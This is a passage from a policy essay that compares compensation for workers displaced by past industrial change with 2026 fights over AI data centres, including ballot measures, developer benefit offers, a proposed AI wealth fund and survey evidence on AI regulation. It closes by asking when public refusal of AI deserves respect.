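The timing of compensation matters because it affects what workers can check before they have to decide whether to consent. Spanish miners knew their retirement terms before their mines closed, while American machinists learned whether they qualified for help only after losing their jobs, from officials who might refuse. *Uncertain Futures* (2023), by Alexander Gazmararian and Dustin Tingley, found similar doubt in American communities that depend on fossil fuels. Many people there doubted that promises of green jobs and investment would survive a change of government, or that the jobs would come to their town. The book therefore argues that governments should make commitments harder to reverse and give local people a part in carrying them out. Describing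 the new jobs more attractively would not remove these doubts.

Law alone is a weaker guarantee than it looks, since Congress had also put American assistance into law. The Spanish agreement also had organisations behind it that would notice a broken promise and could make trouble over it. The miners had an election coming too, and by voting Socialist they could help keep in office the only party that had signed the agreement. The 1.8 points may therefore not show that miners accepted the closures, because a miner who hated them might have voted Socialist just to protect his pension.

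The form of payment seems to matter most when the offer could look like a bribe. In surveys by Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley (2022), people in American and Indian coal regions preferred spending on the whole community to money for displaced workers alone. A shopkeeper in a mining town loses customers when the mine shuts but receives no severance pay. But the Spanish unions insisted on payments for individual miners too, so community investment is better seen as an addition to personal compensation than a substitute.

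Union participation is the hardest of these advantages to copy. Only a minority of mining workers were members, but the unions bargained for the miners, had strong links with the governing party, and could explain the terms to communities that trusted them. Most residents of a candidate waste site have no such organisation, and neither do most American workers, who would have needed one to petition effectively.

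The Spanish deal was also unusually cheap, and the miners' position was unusually weak. The deal cost about €149,000 per miner, including the money for municipalities. A national government can afford that for 1,677 people but might not be able to for a million. The mines had depended on state subsidies, and a 2010 European Union decision already required uncompetitive mines receiving aid to close by the end of 2018. The unions were bargaining over how the mines would close and had little chance of keeping them open. Miners in a profitable industry might have voted for whoever promised to keep the mines open, even if they were offered the same pensions.

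## What the evidence implies for the legitimacy of advanced AI

Unlike the Spanish miners, American towns can often refuse a data centre, because developers usually need local permission to build one. Disputes over that permission show what companies now offer in return for consent and how people respond. They are an imperfect guide to opinion on AI as a whole, since someone who opposes a data centre may object to the noise but not to chatbots.

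### What developers offered and what towns decided

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local ballot measures on data centres. They backed limits or declared their opposition in 40 of the 41 contests tracked by the election website Ballotpedia, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The successful measures included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development and that citizens introduced more than half of the measures. These places aren't a random sample of the country, because people are most likely to organise a ballot measure where they are already angry.

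The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring an independent review and a public hearing for any large project. This was not a direct vote for data centres. The measure would not have affected the one already under construction there, and the mayor argued that a small city couldn't afford the new requirements. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the measure's main backer as saying that residents learned of the data centre only three weeks before work began. The mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer.

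OpenAI made one of the most detailed offers in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). It promised the Georgia county $80 million for schools, health care and other local priorities, on top of the taxes it will pay. It also promised to publish an independent audit every year and to pay the full cost of its electricity supply, so that the project wouldn't raise residents' rates. Residents still objected, and the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Residents Press Commissioners Over OpenAI Data Center* (2026) lists their concerns as power, water, noise and transparency. OpenAI's offer had addressed at least the first two.

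County commissioners unanimously approved the site plan on 17 November while residents held up protest signs, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026). The project needs further approvals. *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reports that the commissioners also postponed until January a decision on a moratorium for future data centres.

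Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* reports that the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland, and that the developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued two days later. The township soon settled. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the township had to let the project go ahead in exchange for $10 million, protection for local water and a fund for dismantling the site. It also had to approve a tax break, which residents denounced. The township accepted the money only after the developer had taken it to court, so the settlement is weak evidence of whether $10 million changed anyone's mind.

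Other generous offers have not clearly succeeded. In DeForest, Wisconsin, the developer QTS would have paid for water, sewer and power improvements under a deal that never took effect (Wisconsin Watch, 2026). In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint has offered a $165 million package that includes $10,000 for every eligible household. Some residents call the payment a bribe (Spotlight PA, 2026).

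Officials, not residents, accepted the offers in Effingham and Saline. Where residents could vote directly, they nearly always chose restrictions. Those votes don't prove the offers had no effect, because nobody measured what the same residents would have thought without them.

### Better messages

Two days after the November votes, OpenAI began calling its data centres "compute campuses". The company justifies the name by saying that regular hardware upgrades will keep skilled workers and local suppliers in work long after construction ends (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presented the week's announcements as a response to the voters. But Slashdot's *OpenAI Might Rebrand Its Data Centers As 'AI Compute Campuses'* (2026) had relayed news of the possible name and a planned "PR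 blitz" the day before the votes.

If messages can help, a message about jobs is a sensible choice. In Latin America, telling people that trade creates jobs raised support for it, while telling them about lower prices did not. But people who live near a data centre can check a claim about jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* puts the average data centre's permanent staff at 157.

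Most of the other evidence is discouraging. American texts in favour of trade made readers slightly more protectionist, and a video on AI's productivity had no detectable average effect on managers. Most Americans already believe the most attractive promise, that AI will help medical research. Lehane himself said that data centres had come to stand for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control of their futures, and a new name does not address any of those worries.

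Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that executives at several leading AI companies were surprised to hear how negative public opinion was.

### Gains that people can see

Microsoft proposes to make the benefits of data centres visible locally. In *California*, a page about a planned site in Santa Clara County, the company promises to keep its data centres from raising electricity prices, replace more water than it uses, create local jobs, add to the tax base, and invest in AI training and nonprofits. It also says it won't ask for or accept local property tax reductions, according to Axios' *Microsoft says its data centers won't burden the locals* (2026). That would remove the main grievance about Saline's tax deal.

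Experiments and votes give this approach some support. Large, definite price cuts made people judge automation as fairer, and British workers who had gained from digital technology became more likely to support the government. Data centres can also benefit homeowners. Linn Valley's *What other communities have experienced*, a local government page, reports that Loudoun County, Virginia, cut its property tax rate from $1.145 per $100 of value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025, with data centres providing much of the tax base. On a house worth $400,000, that lowers the annual tax from $4,580 to $3,220, though rising house prices will have offset some of the saving.

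But a promise that bills won't rise is a promise to prevent a loss, and a resident can't easily see that it is being kept. If her bill stays the same, she has nothing new to notice. If it rises because gas has become more expensive, she may blame the data centre. An independent audit could help if she trusts the auditor.

The benefits can also fail to reach the people who bear the burden. OpenAI is offering eligible students across Georgia $100 of credit for its coding tool, but only Effingham will have to live with the data centre's noise. Free AI tools seem particularly unlikely to win consent, because heavy users of AI oppose local data centres almost as often as non-users do and are just as worried about jobs.

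The Hazle payments avoid that mismatch, but they resemble the Swiss offer that halved acceptance of a waste repository. Residents would also have to live through construction before being paid. Times Leader's *The proposal includes $10,000 grants to every eligible household* reports that households would get the money only after the first building received its occupancy certificate. A survey experiment in the township could show whether the offer increases support or offends residents.

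### A share of the wealth

The larger promise is a share in the wealth that AI creates. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in an industrial policy paper dated 6 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder reports that the fund would pass proceeds from AI growth directly to citizens, and that the paper also suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports the idea, arguing that as machines create more of the value, wealth will go mostly to whoever owns them. The Financial Times column in The Irish Times also favours moving taxes from income to capital.

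A fund directly addresses people's doubt that the gains will reach them. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted in IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026), says many Americans are "not convinced they're going to be the winners" and base that doubt on the past 20 years of technology. Jacobs's survey also suggests that most workers would give up their job for a guaranteed income no higher than their salary.

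The size of the fund matters a great deal, though. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would give each of 340 million Americans about $118 annually. Paying everyone $10,000 a year at the same rate would take $85 trillion. AI may eventually create wealth on that scale, but a clerk who loses a $45,000 salary before then would receive the same $118 as everyone else.

A dividend therefore shares the gains without making up for the losses. Winning the consent of the people who lose out would probably take something more, such as an income guarantee tied to their old pay. Even that would not win over the 20% of workers in Jacobs's survey who refused 120% of their salary.

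The promise could be easier to believe if people owned shares in the fund before their jobs disappeared. They would then have to trust the winners less, like the voters in the 100-person example who received their payment upfront. A fund for everybody would also have more defenders than Trade Adjustment Assistance, because most Americans lost nothing when that program expired. But Congress could still cut the payments, and OpenAI describes its ideas only as a starting point for discussion.

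### Binding safeguards and limits on pace

Binding agreements offer towns more certainty than a company's pledge. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to require such agreements before approving or subsidising large data centres. It says the Brookings Institution (a think tank) and the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) have made similar recommendations. Its main example is Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where developers agreed to contribute $20 million, use no more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day per campus, and pay up to $10 million per building if they fail to use clean energy. A letter of credit, which commits a bank to pay if the developer doesn't, backs those penalties.

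This is a practical answer to the commitment problem, because the city doesn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill. But Lancaster negotiated after demolition had begun, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks this is why the agreement lacks hiring targets and an independent community board. Some protections are also untested, including the terms for dismantling a data centre. Several people interviewed about local agreements for the Federation's *Before Breaking Ground* could not name a single data centre that had closed.

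Moratoriums are a cruder tool. The Maine votes give a town six months to write rules before it has to decide on a project. Moratoriums suit a public that mostly thinks AI is developing too fast, but a town can delay only the projects proposed there.

Beyond data centres, the broadest evidence on safeguards comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in aim, kind of rule-maker and level, with two options for each.

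| Choice | Preferred overall | Countries that differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety or innovation | Safety | China (same direction, but possibly due to chance) |
| Governments or technology firms | Governments | Brazil slightly preferred firms; India and South Africa had no clear preference |
| International or national rules | International | China preferred national rules; the United States had no clear preference |

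People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the gap on either of the other two choices. That gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people must have picked safety roughly 60% of the time.

Support for regulating AI in general was strong in every country and did not differ significantly by occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign that many groups share the concern about losing jobs. That is possible, but respondents were asked only whether AI "requires regulation", and a programmer worried about deepfakes could agree as readily as a clerk worried about her job. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss the demand for regulation as an attempt by a few threatened occupations to protect themselves.

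Distrust of technology firms did not predict support for regulation, but seeing AI as risky did. People who saw AI as risky also had a stronger preference for safety over innovation, as did people who expected AI to affect them personally.

Like the AP-NORC poll, the proposals left out the cost of safety. Safeguards alone may also win little enthusiasm, since most Europeans who saw no benefit in modified food didn't support it even if they thought it was safe.

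### A say before the decision

When OpenAI renamed its data centres, it also published a National Community Compact that promises residents a say in how it builds future sites. Sataua reports that OpenAI will publish construction plans and pay for independent noise studies. It also won't require officials to sign nondisclosure agreements as a condition of talks, apart from narrow protections for matters such as security and trade secrets.

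Secrecy has caused a good deal of the anger, so this last promise could matter. In Columbiana, Alabama, the mayor signed such an agreement without consulting the council, and the reporter Lee Hedgepeth says it later became a major grievance. Bridge Michigan reports that the speed of the deal in Saline shocked residents.

But OpenAI offers a say in how it builds, not whether. The promise applies to sites that OpenAI owns and operates, but in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI (2026) plans to use about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, another company will own and operate the data centre and lease it to OpenAI. OpenAI plans a separate compact for Ohio, but residents can't assume that the national one covers the largest projects.

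Some of the November measures go further and require voter approval for projects that would use more than a set amount of land, power or water. The research supports taking this kind of control seriously. Baron and Jurney's participants often rejected a beneficial reform because it took away a choice, and a trusted selection process may help explain why most people near the new Swiss waste site say they would accept it. Spanish unions could defend the coal agreement to their members because they had helped write it.

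Residents who have a real say can also refuse, as the voters of Nidwalden did when they twice rejected a Swiss nuclear waste repository. A company that consults residents only to get their approval will be disappointed if they refuse, and the residents may feel cheated when they learn why it consulted them.

People have had far less say over AI itself than over the data centres that run it. A town can block a data centre, but it can't stop a local insurance company from replacing its clerks with a model. When OpenAI invited comments on its policy ideas for superintelligence, it received more than 400 responses and then closed the inbox. The comments may have improved the ideas, but they gave nobody a vote on whether to build superintelligence.

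### Where the older cases stop helping

Trade and earlier machines threatened particular occupations, so most voters could feel fairly safe. If AI displaces people in most occupations, the losers could become a majority. In Jain and Mukand's model, this makes a promise of compensation more credible, because a losing majority can vote to tax the winners. But compensating so many people would also be far more expensive. Spain's coal agreement cost about €149,000 per miner, and the same terms for ten million workers would cost about €1.5 trillion.

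The leaders of AI companies also say that their technology could cause a catastrophe. The usual bargain relies on compensating people who are harmed, and nobody can compensate people who have died. The public may find these warnings easier to believe than the promises, since a company has much more reason to advertise a cure than to announce that its product might kill people. Research on dread suggests that a small chance of mass death can outweigh a large expected benefit in people's judgement. Nuclear power recovered from this kind of fear, but its supporters could point to decades of operation.

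The third difference is that workers may lose the power to enforce what others have promised them. A strike works because it stops production. If AI can keep factories and offices running, strikes would be much less of a threat, and workers would have only votes and laws to rely on. It would then make sense for workers to obtain guarantees while employers still need their labor. The Federation of American Scientists likewise advises towns to negotiate before they approve a project, and Lancaster illustrates the disadvantage of starting late. But AI may also leave plenty of work that only people can do, and workers would then keep more of their leverage.

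### Arguments for going ahead without broad consent

Opinion on AI has not improved with use so far, though some people in the industry expect consent to follow once the benefits arrive. The Irish Times suggests that opinion may shift as more people use AI and as it begins to create new kinds of business. The precedents, such as the South Korean exporters who came to defend open trade and the British workers who gained from computers, involve people who knew they had gained personally. Opinion on data centres seems to have worsened as they spread. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) cites an earlier poll by the news site Heatmap in which 44% supported data centres and 42% opposed them, whereas Gallup has since found that seven in ten Americans oppose having one nearby. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

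A company that deploys advanced AI now and counts on public approval later also puts other people at risk. If the benefits disappoint, it can't give a dismissed worker her career back.

The harm caused by delay is a more serious argument. If AI brought forward a cure for a disease that kills 1,000 people a day, waiting six months would lead to about 180,000 deaths. Those people also have a moral claim, which public opposition doesn't cancel. But the public treats medicine differently from other uses of technology. Europeans supported medical biotechnology while they rejected genetically modified food, and Americans expect AI to help medical research while they worry about jobs. Developers could therefore probably win consent for medical uses without first winning it for office automation.

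This separation fails if the cures need the same general systems that replace workers and create the danger, which is roughly what Amodei predicts. The choice is then between the lives that moving faster would save and the lives it would put at risk. Evidence about public opinion can show only that the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it, not which group is larger.

Defenders of going ahead can also say that elected governments already supply consent. Nobody expects a referendum on every invention, and Effingham's commissioners had the legal right to approve a site plan. Direct votes also have flaws, because a town may consider the noise it would hear and ignore the patients elsewhere who would benefit. But this argument only works if a government makes the decision, and AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what to build and release. Elections also combine AI with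 taxes, immigration and every other issue in a single vote. When American voters could vote separately on data centres, they overruled the pro-development side almost everywhere.

Elected officials may also want different things from the people they represent. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Lundgren and Tallberg also judge the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and the market, to be furthest from public preferences, including those of Americans.

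Finally, a country that waits may watch a rival build the technology first. Voters don't seem to find this decisive, since slightly fewer than half of Americans gave high importance to competing with China on AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, China was among the countries with the strongest support for regulation, so the Chinese public isn't demanding an unregulated race either. But Chinese opinion doesn't set Chinese policy, and neither the Chinese nor the American participants preferred international rules, which would be the obvious way to slow both sides. The argument for racing may be right about strategy, but it would still be an argument for overriding people's wishes in an emergency. A government that relied on it would owe them evidence of the emergency and a date for reviewing it.

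### When a refusal deserves respect

A company can raise public approval without earning legitimacy. It can give a popular gift, find a better slogan or wait until people are tired of protesting. To measure legitimacy, researchers would have to ask the people who lost the argument. In Effingham, they could ask the protesters whether the commissioners had listened and whether the commissioners had the right to decide. If most said yes to both, the commissioners' approval of the project would have some legitimacy even if the protesters still hated it.

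An owner's refusal to sell is the easiest refusal to respect. *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the landowner told a developer who wanted her farm, "I don't need your money". If she had sold, she would have borne the loss herself, and the developer could look for land elsewhere.

A town's refusal is a harder case because it also affects people outside the town. Michigan restricts a local government's power to ban a lawful use of land completely. Such rules make sense because if every town could refuse a hospital, a prison or a power line, nobody would have one. That justifies choosing a site by a fair procedure, but not forcing a project on the first town that seems too weak to resist. Nidwalden's second refusal stood, and twenty years later Switzerland had a proposed site that most people nearby said they would accept. The Federation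 of American Scientists treats opposition, including calls for a moratorium, as a legitimate response when a developer's commitments fall short, and notes that a town has bargaining power because it might refuse.

People who refuse advanced AI as a whole cannot move away from it. They would bear the consequences, some of which may be permanent, whereas a delay would only postpone many of the benefits. Their refusal therefore carries more weight than a town's, although patients who would die during the delay have a strong claim on the other side. It also matters how settled the refusal is. Many people changed their answers about AI between Annenberg's two surveys, so a single unfavorable poll does not establish that the public has refused. A refusal deserves much more respect if it persists after a campaign in which people heard an honest account of the benefits and received a guaranteed offer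 of compensation for their losses.

Companies and governments can still try to change people's minds by responding to their objections, for example by reducing noise, guaranteeing payments or publishing the risks. They are only managing opponents if they hide a project until the contracts are ready or ask for comments after the decision is final. In practice, the two approaches differ in whether the developer would have stopped if people had kept saying no.
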